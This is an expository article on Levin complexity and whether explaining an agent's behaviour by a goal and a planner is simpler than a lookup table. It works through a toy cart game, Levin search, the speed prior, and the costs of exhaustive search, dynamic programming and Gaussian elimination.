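# Levin complexity and the cost of explaining behaviour by a goal and a planner

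## What does it mean to describe behaviour by a goal and a planner?

An agent, in the broad sense of decision theory and AI research, is anything that receives observations and takes actions, such as a chess program or a rat in a maze. We can describe what an agent does by listing its action for every situation it could meet, or by stating a goal and supplying a planner, a procedure that searches for the actions that best achieve the goal. The list is long but quick to consult, while the goal and planner are short but may take an enormous time to run. Which description counts as simpler depends on how much weight we give to running time. Levin complexity is one way to set that weight, by adding a term for running time to the length of a program.

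The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" holds, roughly, that whether a system is a goal-directed agent depends only on how well a description in terms of beliefs and desires models it, and not on any observer-independent fact. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) builds its own definition on this view. But a good fit is not enough, since every behaviour fits the goal of behaving in exactly that way. A natural second requirement is that the description be short, and its length can be measured.

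### A game with three moves

Here is an invented game small enough to write out in full. A cart starts on cell 0 of a long track, and a charger sits on cell 1. The cart moves three times, one cell left or right each time. After each of the first two moves, a gust of wind pushes the cart one cell left or right, and a sensor detects the direction. The cart's task is to be on the charger after its third move.

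The horizon, T, is the number of decisions the agent makes in one episode, so T = 3. The cart has a = 2 available actions and o = 2 possible observations at each step. If the first gust blows right and the second left, and the cart moves right, left, right, it ends on cell 1. Those three moves are its action sequence, the record of one episode. The sequence describes the agent poorly because it omits what the cart would have done if the gusts had blown differently. If the cart made the same three moves while both gusts blew left, it would end on cell −1, two cells from the charger.

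A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history of observations. Kaelbling and colleagues (1998, *Artificial Intelligence*) draw a policy as a tree. The top node holds the first action, and a branch for each possible observation leads to a node holding the next action. They also explain that the rule needs the history, not just the latest observation, because different places can look the same. In their example, three of the four cells in a corridor look identical, so an agent without memory would have to take the same action in all three.

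Written out as a lookup table, which lists the action for each history separately, the cart's policy has seven entries:

| Gusts so far | Next move |
|---|---|
| none | right |
| right | left |
| left | right |
| right, right | left |
| right, left | right |
| left, right | left |
| left, left | right |

Each of the seven entries has two choices, so there are 2^7 = 128 possible policies, and only this one reaches the charger whatever the wind does.

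The second description of the same behaviour has two parts, a goal and a planner. The goal gives an outcome a score of 1 if the cart is on cell 1 after its last move, and 0 otherwise. To choose a move, the planner follows each available move through every possible sequence of gusts and later moves to the end of the game, and scores the end positions. It then averages the scores over the gusts, treating both directions as equally likely and assuming that the cart will choose well at its later turns, and picks the move with the highest average.

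Suppose the cart has moved right and the first gust has also blown right, so it is on cell 2 with two moves left. If it now moves left to cell 1, the next gust will carry it to cell 0 or cell 2, and it can reach the charger from either one with its last move. The average score is 1. If it moves right to cell 3, a gust to the right puts the charger out of reach and a gust to the left leaves it one move away, so the average score is 1/2. The planner therefore picks left, which is the second line of the table. Running the planner on the other six histories produces the other six lines. Planning by evaluating every possible course of events up to the horizon is called exhaustive search. G is the length in bits of the whole program, including both goal and planner.

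So the two descriptions agree on every move. Rohin Shah makes the same point with noughts and crosses in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018). One agent reads the rules and searches for the best move, the other looks up its moves in a giant table, and they play identically. If someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses, the searching agent still plays optimally, but the agent with the table loses to nearly anyone.

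### How long the listings are

An action sequence is T choices among a actions, which takes T log₂ a bits. For the cart that is 3 bits.

The table is longer because it has an entry for every history. There is one history before the first decision (the empty one), o before the second, o² before the third, and so on up to o^(T−1) before the last. The total is

1 + o + o² + … + o^(T−1) = (o^T − 1)/(o − 1),

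and each entry costs log₂ a bits. Aras, Dutech and Charpillet (2007), in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps*, reach this formula by counting the nodes of a policy tree, and their own example is the case of two observations and three steps, with its seven nodes. The textbook-style *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has the same count. Both works also give the number of different policies, which is a raised to the power of the number of histories. The base-2 logarithm of that number is the length of the table in bits, so no code that treats all policies alike can do better.

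Some papers, such as *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011), index the table by actions as well as observations. The count then becomes 1 + ao + (ao)² + …, which for the cart is 21 entries instead of 7. An agent that follows a fixed deterministic policy doesn't need the extra 14 entries, because its past observations already determine its past actions. Those entries cover only histories in which the agent took an action other than the one in its table.

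For an agent with two actions and two observations the lengths grow like this:

| Horizon T | Action sequence (bits) | Lookup table (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 |
| 30 | 30 | 1,073,741,823 |

The table is longer than the action sequence only because it also covers histories that didn't occur. If the environment can return only one observation (o = 1), there is one history per step, and the table shrinks to the action sequence. The goal-plus-planner program need not grow with the number of moves, because the same test and recipe work for three moves or thirty. If the program took 1,000 bits, it would be much longer than the table for the three-move cart, but 23 bits shorter than the table at T = 10 and about a thousand times shorter at T = 20.

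### Program length as a measure

Kolmogorov complexity is the standard common scale for comparing a table with a program. It is defined relative to a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program (a general-purpose programming language will do). The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program on that computer that prints x and stops. For a policy, x is the column of moves in the table, read from top to bottom.

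K depends on the choice of language, but only up to an additive constant. A program in one language can run in another with an interpreter in front of it, so switching languages lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. This constant matters little for large objects but can outweigh everything else for small ones. For example, one can design a language in which any particular seven-bit string has a one-bit program, so it is meaningless to ask for "the" complexity of the cart's table at T = 3. It is still meaningful to ask how the lengths grow with the horizon. Whether the program prints the whole table or takes one history and returns one move also changes the length by at most a constant, since a short loop turns either kind of program into the other.

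Unlike the table, the planner has to know how moves and gusts shift the cart. The usual convention is not to count the length of this information. We write K(x | E) for the length of the shortest program that prints x when given E, a description of the environment, which for the cart includes the rules of movement and the horizon. G is a conditional length of this kind. The convention favours the planner, especially for an agent in the real world, where E would have to cover a good deal of physics. But if the rules are the same at every step, counting E would add only a fixed length to the planner's side, and a table that doubles in length with each step eventually outgrows any fixed length.

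Very few policies have a description much shorter than their table. There are fewer than 2^(n−c+1) programs of n − c bits or less, so fewer than one in 2^(c−1) tables of n bits can be shortened by c bits or more. For ten bits, that is fewer than one in 512. Programs of at most G bits can generate fewer than 2^(G+1) of the 2^1,048,575 policies that exist for two actions and two observations at T = 20. Policies generated by a short goal are therefore very rare, which is why finding a short goal for an observed behaviour looks like a discovery about that behaviour.

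Behaviour can also have a short description that doesn't mention a goal. The cart's column of moves alternates between right and left at every horizon. The rule "start by moving right, then always move against the latest gust" produces these moves, and it is short and fast and doesn't mention the charger. If every goal came with such a rule, nobody would need a search. Liberatore (2011), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, gives strong reason to think that some goals don't. He studies decision problems whose rules have a compact description, and represents policies as Boolean circuits. These are networks of logic gates that take in the situation and put out an action, and a small one is both short to write and quick to evaluate. He proves that for some of these problems every optimal policy needs a circuit whose size grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem,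 unless the polynomial hierarchy (a series of complexity classes above NP) collapses, which complexity theorists consider unlikely. In such cases a planner can still be short, but it can't also be fast.

### The argument from short descriptions

Michele Campolo (2020), in *Goals and short descriptions*, used these ideas to distinguish agents with a goal from agents without one. His setup consists of a set of actions, a set of observations O and some environmental data D, which corresponds to E. A policy is a string with one action for each observation. Most such strings are incompressible, so a generic lookup table has complexity K(π | D) of about |O|, the number of observations (strictly, |O| log₂ a, where a is the number of actions). This complexity grows with the environment.

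Campolo then considers a policy that comes from a reward. A procedure p reads D and assigns a reward to each situation, and a training algorithm RL (reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward) turns the rewards into a policy, so that π = RL(p(D)). His example is a maze where every square carries the same small penalty except the exit, which carries a reward of 1. Since p only has to recognise the exit, the description stays the same length for a maze of any size, while the table gets longer as the maze gets bigger.

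On Campolo's account, a reward function counts as a goal only if the reward procedure is short relative to the environment. The existence of a reward function is not enough, because he grants, following Shah, that a suitably contrived reward can produce any policy. A reward that assigns a different value to every square without any pattern is as long as the table, so it saves nothing. He admits that D is "underspecified and not completely formal", and he expects the saving but does not prove it. It is easy to show, however, that if the two procedures together produce π, their combined length is an upper bound on K(π | D), up to the constant. He also says that the reasoning carries over from single observations to histories. The saving is then far larger, because the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon.

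The weakness came up in the comments under the post, where one reader pointed out that search methods are generally simpler algorithms than methods that go straight from input to action, but slower to run. He then gave an example modelled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, in which the rule that recognises checkmate takes 100 bytes, the training code 50,000 bytes and the trained network a billion. He reasoned that the player's Kolmogorov complexity must be 50,000 bytes, because a machine could spend a year on self-play, compute the network and then start using it, and the measure would not count the year. He had been thinking of the algorithm that runs while the agent plays, which is a different object, so he withdrew his objection.

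Campolo's reply was about an even more extreme program, which generates the complete game tree from the rules and reads off a winning policy. He called it probably the simplest agent that wins at chess, given D. That is plausible if simplicity means program length, but no computer will ever finish running the program.

Plain program length thus understates the complexity of explaining behaviour by a goal, because it ignores the computation needed to turn the goal into actions. Anyone who wants to predict an agent's next move from its goal has to do that computation or wait while a machine does it, whereas with the table they only have to look the move up. If computation time adds no bits, "win at chess" together with an absurdly slow planner counts as a good explanation of a grandmaster's play. If each step adds too many, any explanation that uses search comes out longer than the table it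 was meant to replace. We therefore have to decide how many bits to add for each step of computation.

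## Why does Levin's measure charge the logarithm of running time?

In the measure named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, each doubling of the running time costs one bit. The Levin complexity of an object x is

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t(p, x) },

where the minimum runs over all programs p that print x, |p| is the length of the program in bits, and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes to print x. A program that runs for 1,024 steps costs its length plus 10 bits. If it ran for 2,048 steps, it would cost its length plus 11.

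A deadline would be a simpler way to account for time. The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. As Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) note in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* when they contrast it with Kt, someone has to choose t in advance. The running time of a planner that finishes just before the deadline then adds nothing to the measure, while a planner that finishes just after it doesn't count as a description at all. Kt needs no deadline, and its logarithm comes from the time a particular kind of search takes to find x.

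### From brute-force search to Kt

Soviet mathematicians called brute-force search *perebor*, and from the 1950s they tried to establish which problems cannot be solved by any essentially faster method. In a history of that work, Trakhtenbrot (1984) traces Levin's interest in perebor to these discussions and to the more specific task of computing Kolmogorov complexity when programs have limited time to run.

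*Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973) is two journal pages long. Computer scientists remember it mainly for the theory of NP-completeness, which Levin developed independently of Stephen Cook and Richard Karp. A second theorem in the paper is about solving search problems, in which a proposed solution is quick to check. Levin states that every such problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and an added term polynomial in the length of the input. He gives no proof, and Kt doesn't appear in the paper.

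*Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, which Levin published in 1984, mostly ignores the speed of computation, but one short section defines Kt and connects it with the earlier theorem. Searching through candidate solutions in order of increasing Kt, rather than increasing length, is as fast as any other search up to a constant factor. Levin used natural logarithms for both program length and time, so his values differ from those in bits only by a constant factor, and the trade-off between length and time is the same.

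### Sharing out the computing time

Suppose we are looking for x and have a test that recognises it, but we don't know which program prints it. We can't run the programs one after another, because some never stop and there is no general way to tell which. Levin search therefore runs all of them side by side and gives each program p a share 2^(−|p|) of the computing time.

The programs' shares of computing time must not add up to more than 1. The Kraft inequality guarantees this if the programs are self-delimiting, which means that no program is the beginning of another. For example, if the only programs were 0, 10 and 11, their shares would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Without this restriction, the 2^n strings of any one length n would use up all the computing time by themselves.

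A program that needs t steps and receives a share 2^(−|p|) finishes once the whole search has taken about

2^|p| × t

steps. The base-2 logarithm of this number is |p| + log₂ t, which is the quantity that Kt minimises. The program with the lowest Kt cost is therefore the one that the search finishes first. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the same bound, but includes in t the time needed to check the program's output. He points out that Levin search is only useful if the check is fast.

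The number of search steps grows in direct proportion to a program's running time, even though the logarithm can make Kt look lenient towards slow programs. It grows exponentially with the program's length, because each extra bit doubles the number of programs we may have to try.

The log₂ t term doesn't depend on how we choose the shares. If a program gets a fixed share w, it finishes after t/w steps, and the logarithm of that is log₂(1/w) + log₂ t. The shares only determine how much a program's length adds to this sum. Hutter describes a variant called SIMPLE, which he takes from a textbook by Li and Vitányi. We number all programs, run the first at every second step, the second at every second of the remaining steps, and so on, so the k-th program has a share of 2^(−k). A 20-bit program could be a million places down the list, and the sum would then be a million plus log₂ t. Hutter notes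 that SIMPLE is still at most a constant factor slower than Levin search, because Levin search is one of the programs on the list.

If each program p got a share 2^(−|p|/2) of the computing time, each bit of its length would add only half a bit to the measure, instead of the full bit it adds in Kt. But the three programs 0, 10 and 11 would then need about 1.7 times the available time, and the shares of all programs for a universal computer would add up to infinity. So among rules that depend only on length and shrink the share by a constant factor for each extra bit, 2^(−|p|) gives long programs the largest possible shares.

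### The search in phases

No computer can divide its time among infinitely many programs at once, so in practice the search proceeds in phases. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a version called FAST, which omits the test and prints everything that any program produces. In phase i, FAST runs every program p whose length |p| is at most i from the start for 2^(i−|p|) steps.

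A program that needs t steps finishes in phase i if 2^(i−|p|) is at least t, which is the same as saying that i is at least |p| + log₂ t. So a program finishes in phase i exactly when its Kt cost is at most i, as Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, spell out. (The speed prior, which comes up later, is a probability distribution that Schmidhuber built on these phases.)

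Starting every program again in each phase adds little to the total running time. The shares add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps. The first k phases together take at most 2 + 4 + … + 2^k steps, which is less than 2^(k+1). By the end of phase k, FAST has printed every string whose Kt is at most k.

Suppose two programs print the same x. One is 20 bits long and takes 2^30 steps, and the other is 45 bits long and takes 2^5 = 32 steps.

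| Phase | Steps given to the 20-bit program | Steps given to the 45-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 45 | 33,554,432 | 1 |
| 49 | 536,870,912 | 16 |
| 50 | 1,073,741,824 | 32 |

Both programs get only halfway in phase 49 and finish in phase 50. Both score 50 under Levin's measure, since 20 + 30 = 45 + 5 = 50. On a machine that performs a billion steps per second, the 20-bit program takes about a second and the 45-bit program 32 billionths of a second. The search takes up to 26 days to get through phase 50, whichever program we want to find. Under plain Kolmogorov complexity, the 20-bit program would score 25 bits lower than the 45-bit one.

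Levin's measure therefore counts one extra bit of program the same as one doubling of running time. A trick that speeds up a planner but takes 10 bits to write down lowers the total complexity only if it makes the planner more than 1,024 times faster. Very long computations add few bits. If a machine had performed a billion steps per second since the Big Bang, its running time would add about 88 bits, as much as eleven characters of ordinary text.

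In the earlier AlphaZero-like example, a year of self-play at 10^18 steps per second adds about 85 bits to the 400,000 bits (50,000 bytes) of training code. So Kt includes the training, but by this measure the network is still hardly more complex than the code that trained it.

### Whether another measure could do better

Levin (1984) also claims that Kt is, up to a constant factor, the smallest measure for which an algorithm can list all objects with value n in time e^n (2^n if we count in bits). He doesn't give the proof, but the idea is simple. Suppose another measure F also lets us list all objects with F(x) = n within 2^n steps. The list has at most 2^n entries, so n bits are enough to give x's position. A program that produces the list and prints the entry in that position is about n bits long and runs for about 2^n steps, so Kt(x) is at most about 2n, which is twice F(x).

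Adding a fixed number of bits per step fails this standard. Printing a row of a million zeros takes at least a million steps, so a measure that added one bit per step would give the row over a million bits. The row's Kt is the length of a short loop plus about 20 bits. But the argument doesn't determine how many bits to add each time the running time doubles. A measure that added two bits per doubling would never exceed twice Kt, so it would pass too. Optimality up to a constant factor supports using the logarithm, while the rate of exactly one bit per doubling comes from the way Levin search divides time among programs.

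### A ceiling on the cost, and on the time

Every object has at least one fast program, which contains the object and copies it out. This program is a constant number of bits longer than x and takes time proportional to |x|, so

Kt(x) ≤ |x| + log₂ |x| + c,

where the constant c depends on the machine. Schmidhuber has the same bound in terms of steps, since FAST prints every string of n bits within a constant times n × 2^n steps. For a lookup table, the copying adds almost nothing. The table with two actions and two observations at T = 20 has 1,048,575 bits, and copying it adds about 20 more.

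This upper bound also limits how long a useful program can run. If a program needs more than 2^c × |x| × 2^|x| steps, its length plus the logarithm of its running time is greater than for the program that copies x, however short it is. Kolmogorov complexity has no such limit and is uncomputable, and Goldberg and colleagues give both as reasons why it can't be the foundation for a theory of efficient learning. To compute Kt, we only have to run finitely many programs, each for a limited number of steps, so it is computable, although no known method is fast.

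FAST can print a string early without identifying it as the right one, which is why Levin search needs a test. Schmidhuber's example is Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. No algorithm can compute all the binary digits of Ω, yet FAST prints the first n of them within a constant times n × 2^n steps. It can do this only because it also prints every other string of n bits, and nobody has a fast way to pick out the right one.

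### The same bound for solving problems

Recent work on AI agents uses the bound in a different form. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, consider a universal solver U, a single system that can tackle any task whose solutions a checker can verify. They compare it with a solver A built for one task. Crediting Levin and the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, they write

T_U(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) × T_A(x),

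where T_U(x) and T_A(x) are the times that U and A take on problem x, and ℓ(A) is the length of A's description. This is the number of steps in Levin search again, and its logarithm is ℓ(A) + log₂ T_A(x). They admit that the factor 2^ℓ(A) can be astronomically large. For a specialised solver of 1,000 bits, it has 302 digits.

Achille and Soatto treat learning as a way to reduce this factor. A new solver that can reuse routines from earlier tasks has a shorter description. Shortening the description from 45 bits to 35 makes the bound 1,024 times smaller. They also show that the maximum speed-up, measured in doublings, equals the number of bits of information the training data share with the solution.

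A universal solver has to be able to abandon a slow program and come back to it later, as the phases of FAST allow. A simpler solver would draw a program at random with probability 2^(−|p|), run it to the end and then draw another. Achille and Soatto show that its expected running time is infinite, even if an oracle removes all programs that never stop, because infinitely many programs run for 2^|p| steps and each adds one step to the average.

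These bounds apply to someone who has to search for the program. An observer who already has the cart's goal and planner, and only wants to know its next move, waits t steps, not log₂ t. Hutter's algorithm lies between these two situations. It searches for proofs that a program solves the problem correctly within a certain time, and then runs the fastest program it has found so far. Its running time is at most five times that of any program with such a proof, plus further terms. Those terms grow exponentially with length, but the exponential no longer multiplies the program's whole running time. If the time bounds are quick to compute, the extra terms become negligible on hard enough inputs, and a program that runs twice as fast is then preferable even if it is longer by any fixed number of bits.

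## What does an exhaustive search cost under Levin's measure?

We can count the steps an exhaustive planner takes, so we can put a number on its cost and compare it with the cost of a listing. Let c be the number of steps the planner needs to evaluate one outcome, which means following one course of events from the first decision to the last and scoring the result. If it evaluates N outcomes, it runs for about cN steps, and the goal-plus-planner description costs

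G + log₂ N + log₂ c.

The costs that follow are short derivations from the definition of Kt, not published theorems.

The value of c affects the cost much less than N does, because N can grow exponentially with the horizon. If each evaluation took a thousand times as long, the cost would rise by only 10 bits. Evaluation can be slow where chance affects the result, because one trial may not distinguish a good policy from a lucky one. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) therefore adapts Levin search to such tasks with a version that drops a policy as soon as it looks incorrect or its allotted steps run out.

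### A single action sequence

Suppose the cart knows in advance which way every gust will blow. It then only needs a sequence of T moves, and there are a^T of them. The planner can try them one after another until one passes the test. As Achille and Soatto point out, this always works when a solution exists and we can check it, but the time grows exponentially with the length of the solution. The description costs

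G + T log₂ a + log₂ c.

Writing the sequence out costs T log₂ a bits, plus about log₂ T for the time it takes to copy T moves. To evaluate an outcome the planner has to follow all T moves, so c is at least about T. The goal-plus-planner description is therefore dearer than the listing by at least about G, whatever the horizon. Here are the costs for two actions, if G is 1,000 bits and each evaluation takes 50 steps per move:

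| Horizon T | Listing the sequence (bits) | Goal and exhaustive search (bits) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 1,030 | 1,006 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 2,016 | 1,006 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,020 | 1,001,026 | 1,006 |

In the last row, the goal takes 1,000 bits against a million by program length alone, but under Kt the search time adds back the whole difference.

When many sequences share opening moves, the planner could simulate those moves only once, but this saves at most about log₂ T bits. It could also stop at the first success. If that is the r-th sequence it tries, the search adds log₂ r bits instead of T log₂ a. But then a program without a goal can contain the number r and print the r-th sequence from the same ordering, which also takes about log₂ r bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends.

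Stopping at the first success may also produce the wrong sequence. If the gusts blow right and then left, three of the eight possible sequences end on the charger. A planner that tries right before left finds "right, right, left" first, but the cart moved right, left, right. The program would need a few extra bits to select the cart's sequence.

This tie between searching and listing is one reason to use a logarithm. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has proposed a measure of goal-directed intelligence that combines program length with the logarithms of running times. She takes logarithms so that a brute-force search over n bits counts roughly as much as hard-coding n bits.

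*Exorcizing the Speed Prior?*, an online post, uses the same tie to address the worry that searching for a program that solves a hard problem might turn up an intelligent agent with its own goals. The post uses a prior that halves a program's probability for each extra bit of length and each doubling of running time, so it ranks programs by length plus log time, as Kt does. It argues that the agent can't be more probable than a program that contains the solution. If the agent finds the solution by brute force, the search time lowers its probability by as much as the solution's length would have.

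An agent might search more cleverly. The author assumes that it can do so only with built-in knowledge, and that the time saved is exponential in the amount of knowledge. The simplest example is knowing the start of the answer. A program that contains the first 8 moves of a 20-move sequence has 2^12 sequences left to try, and 8 + 12 = 20. With 15 moves, the sum is 15 + 5, which is also 20. The author calls the argument "very fake" and the assumption possibly crazy, but the arithmetic is right for this kind of knowledge.

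Levin's measure is also right for probabilistic hints. In *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) adapted Levin search to trees of moves. Their algorithm uses a guide that assigns a probability to each available move. It tries sequences in increasing order of length divided by probability. They prove that it reaches a solution of length d and probability π after expanding at most d/π positions. Suppose the guide gives the correct move a probability of 0.9 at each of 20 decisions. The whole sequence then has a probability of about 0.12, so the search expands at most about 165 positions, compared with about a million without a guide.

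But the guide shortens the listing too. A standard code can use the same probabilities to write the sequence in about log₂(1/0.12), or 3 bits. Copying it out adds about 4 bits for time, for a total of about 7, which is also roughly the base-2 logarithm of 165. The guide is therefore as useful for writing down the answer as for finding it. If the guide is a trained neural network, as it was in the experiments by Orseau and colleagues, both programs have to include the network. Only the program that searches also needs a test for the goal.

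### A whole policy

To find a whole policy, the planner has to consider what the agent might observe as well as what it might do. With a actions and o observations at each of T steps, there are about (ao)^T courses of events. One sweep of this tree takes about c(ao)^T steps, and the description costs

G + T log₂(ao) + log₂ c.

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, give the same growth rate for this kind of search, which they call the expectimax operation. They consider the running time unacceptable for all but tiny horizons. They are right about running the search on a computer, but Levin's measure counts only the logarithm of that time, which is a small number of bits.

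With two actions, two observations, T = 20 and c = 1,000, an exhaustive search takes about 10^15 steps, or 13 days at a billion steps per second, which adds 50 bits to Levin's measure. If G is 1,000 bits, the goal-plus-planner description totals 1,050 bits, while the lookup table alone is 1,048,575 bits. Each further decision adds 2 bits for the search and doubles the length of the table.

For the three-move cart, the formula gives 64 courses of events, but there are only 32 because no gust follows the last move. In general, leaving out the last observation saves log₂ o bits, which we can ignore.

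### Searching again after every observation

The sweep finds the best first move, but the program must also produce all the other moves. It could record the best move at every point it passes, or it could store nothing and search again at each history, as the cart's planner did. The second method repeats the search for exponentially many histories, but this hardly changes the program's total under Levin's measure.

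After t observations there are o^t histories, with T − t decisions left in each. A new search from one of them evaluates about (ao)^(T−t) outcomes, so all the searches at that stage together evaluate

o^t × (ao)^(T−t) = (ao)^T / a^t

outcomes. Each stage therefore needs only 1/a as much work as the one before. There are more histories, but the searches get shorter even faster. Adding up the stages gives

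(ao)^T × (1 + 1/a + 1/a² + …) < (ao)^T × a/(a − 1).

With two actions, repeating the search at every history at most doubles the running time, which adds at most one bit. With ten actions, the running time grows by a factor of at most 10/9, which adds at most about 0.15 bits. The cart's planner evaluates 32 outcomes for the first move, 16 for the two possible second moves together and 8 for the four possible third moves together, for a total of 56, which is less than twice 32.

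### Why policies come out cheaper

A planner could also search for a policy much less efficiently, by going through complete lookup tables. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* describes this brute-force method, which evaluates every deterministic policy and keeps the best. Testing each of the cart's 128 policies against the four possible pairs of gusts takes 512 evaluations, compared with 32 for the sweep.

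The gap is much larger at longer horizons. At T = 20 there are 2^1,048,575 policies, so going through them adds 1,048,575 bits for their number alone, which is exactly the length of the table. The goal and the table therefore tie again, as they did for single sequences. A goal and planner have lower Levin complexity than the table only if the planner can avoid searching through tables.

It can avoid this because the cart's best move after a gust to the right doesn't depend on what it would have done after a gust to the left. The planner can therefore search the two branches separately, and the total running time is the sum of the two. If there are a million histories and the search at each takes a thousand steps, the total is a billion steps, whose logarithm is 30 bits. The million answers still take a million bits to write down. The length of the program that finds them counts only once,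 however many table entries it fills in.

A single sequence allows no such reuse if the planner can only test the moves all together. Twenty moves with two options each give 2^20 combinations, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 20, one bit for each move.

*An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) gives a similar reason for planning with histories. Many policies can share a history, so a planner can reuse a computation about a history more often than one about a complete policy.

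The branches are not independent when a team of agents can't share what they observe, because the best move for one agent depends on what the others would do after observations that it can't see. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that finding an optimal policy takes essentially exponential time for one agent that can't see the full state of its environment, and essentially doubly exponential time for a team. The logarithm of a doubly exponential time is still exponential, like the length of the team's lookup tables. So in the hardest cases, explaining a team's behaviour by a common goal may save little or nothing under Kt, unless someone finds a better planning method.

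For a single agent, Levin's measure does give a saving, but only because it counts 10^15 steps as 50 bits. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* describes replacing a policy by a search for the policy as a "compression trick" that stops working once the amount of computation is fixed, because the search uses time and memory that could have gone into running a better policy. This is a good objection for a machine that has to act within a second, but it has little force under Kt, which has no deadline.

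### Planners that use structure

Exhaustive search repeats a lot of work when different sequences of events lead to the same situation. The cart ends up back on cell 0 if it moves right and the gust pushes it left, or if it moves left and the gust pushes it right. The best continuation from there is the same in both cases, so the planner only needs to compute it once and store the result.

Dynamic programming does this systematically, working backwards from the last decision. In the version that *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) describes, the planner computes a value for every state of the environment at every step up to the horizon. With S states, a actions and T steps, there are S × a × T combinations to consider. If each action has only a few possible results, the planning adds roughly

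log₂(S × a × T)

bits. At T = 20 the cart can't get further than 39 cells from its starting point, so there are at most 79 states and 3,160 combinations. The planning adds about 12 bits, compared with 40 for the number of courses of events in an exhaustive search.

We lose some of this saving if the program has to print the full table. The time needed to print its million or so entries already contributes about 20 bits, however quickly the planner finds the moves.

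The number of states can also be very large. If no two histories lead to the same state, the planner has to give every history its own value, and dynamic programming is no faster than the exhaustive sweep. A faulty sensor can have a similar effect, because the cart would have to plan with probabilities for where it might be, and there could be as many different sets of probabilities as histories. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) states that environments whose state the agent can see are efficient to solve in theory, but that large ones still need better practical algorithms.

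Structure, when it helps, can break the tie for single sequences too. Suppose the cart knows all the gusts in advance and makes 1,000 moves. There are 2^1,000 sequences but at most 3,999 cells, so dynamic programming considers about 8 million combinations. This adds 23 bits, whereas exhaustive search would add about 1,000.

A planner can also save time by recognising when it is halfway. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) gives the example of a tree with 2^100 leaves, only one of which is the solution. At depth 50, 1,000 positions are marked, but the solution lies below only one of them. Finding all the marked positions and then searching below each takes about 1,001 × 2^51 visits, which adds 61 bits to Levin's measure instead of 100.

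The algorithm that Orseau and colleagues propose starts a search at every position and divides the effort among these searches by weight. If an ordinary search takes time X, theirs takes about q times the q-th root of X in the best case with q good starting points. For a path of 1,000 binary moves with 20 such points, evenly spaced, this gives about 20 × 2^50 visits, or 54 bits. The search times of the stages add instead of multiplying, like those of the branches of a policy. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2026) builds on the same division of effort. A planner that uses such starting points needs a way to recognise them, and the length of that method counts towards G unless the description of the environment supplies it.

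### The reply from Gaussian elimination

A commenter on *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* gives a simpler counterexample to the assumption that faster search always requires a correspondingly longer program. The example is solving a system of linear equations in which every unknown is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Brute force takes time exponential in the number of unknowns. Gaussian elimination, which combines equations to remove one unknown after another, takes polynomial time, and its program has the same length for any number of unknowns.

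We can turn this into a problem about actions. An agent faces a panel with n buttons and n lamps, where each button switches some of the lamps on or off. It goes along the row of buttons once, deciding whether to press each one, and its goal is to finish with every lamp on. Pressing a button twice has no effect, so this is a system of n equations of the commenter's kind. We assume the wiring allows only one solution, which takes n bits to list.

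With 10,000 buttons, the listing takes about 10,013 bits under Levin's measure, including the time to copy it. Exhaustive search exceeds that by at least about G. Gaussian elimination takes about n³ = 10^12 steps, which adds only 40 bits. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the goal-plus-planner description totals 1,040 bits, roughly a tenth of the listing.

This comparison leaves out the wiring because it is part of the description of the environment. Random wiring would take n² bits to write down, far more than the solution, and counting those bits would reverse the result. If the wiring were regular, for example if each button switched its own lamp and the lamps next to it, its description would be short, and the comparison would favour the goal even if we counted the wiring.

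The tie for single sequences therefore applies to exhaustive search, not to goals in general. Even a very slow planner could break it. If a short program could find a 1,000-bit sequence in 2^500 steps, the search would add only 500 bits. No computer could finish that search, but the program would still score lower than the list on Levin's measure, as long as it was shorter than 500 bits.

The commenter grants that the assumption is more plausible if the search problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such problems. But the commenter argues that if all intelligence worked like this, any intelligent agent would need an enormous description, and no method of building the agent would be better than brute-force search. The commenter thinks it more likely that the assumption is a bad model of intelligence.

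Another commenter applied the assumption to humans. The post had suggested that people search well because evolution has stored a lot of compressed advice in their genes. The commenter puts the human genome at about 4 billion bits and humanity's running time at about 10^36 neuron firings. The logarithm of that running time is only 120 bits, so almost all of the total has to come from the genome. Yet people have produced far more than 4 billion bits of text, and most of it would stop making sense if half the letters were replaced at random.

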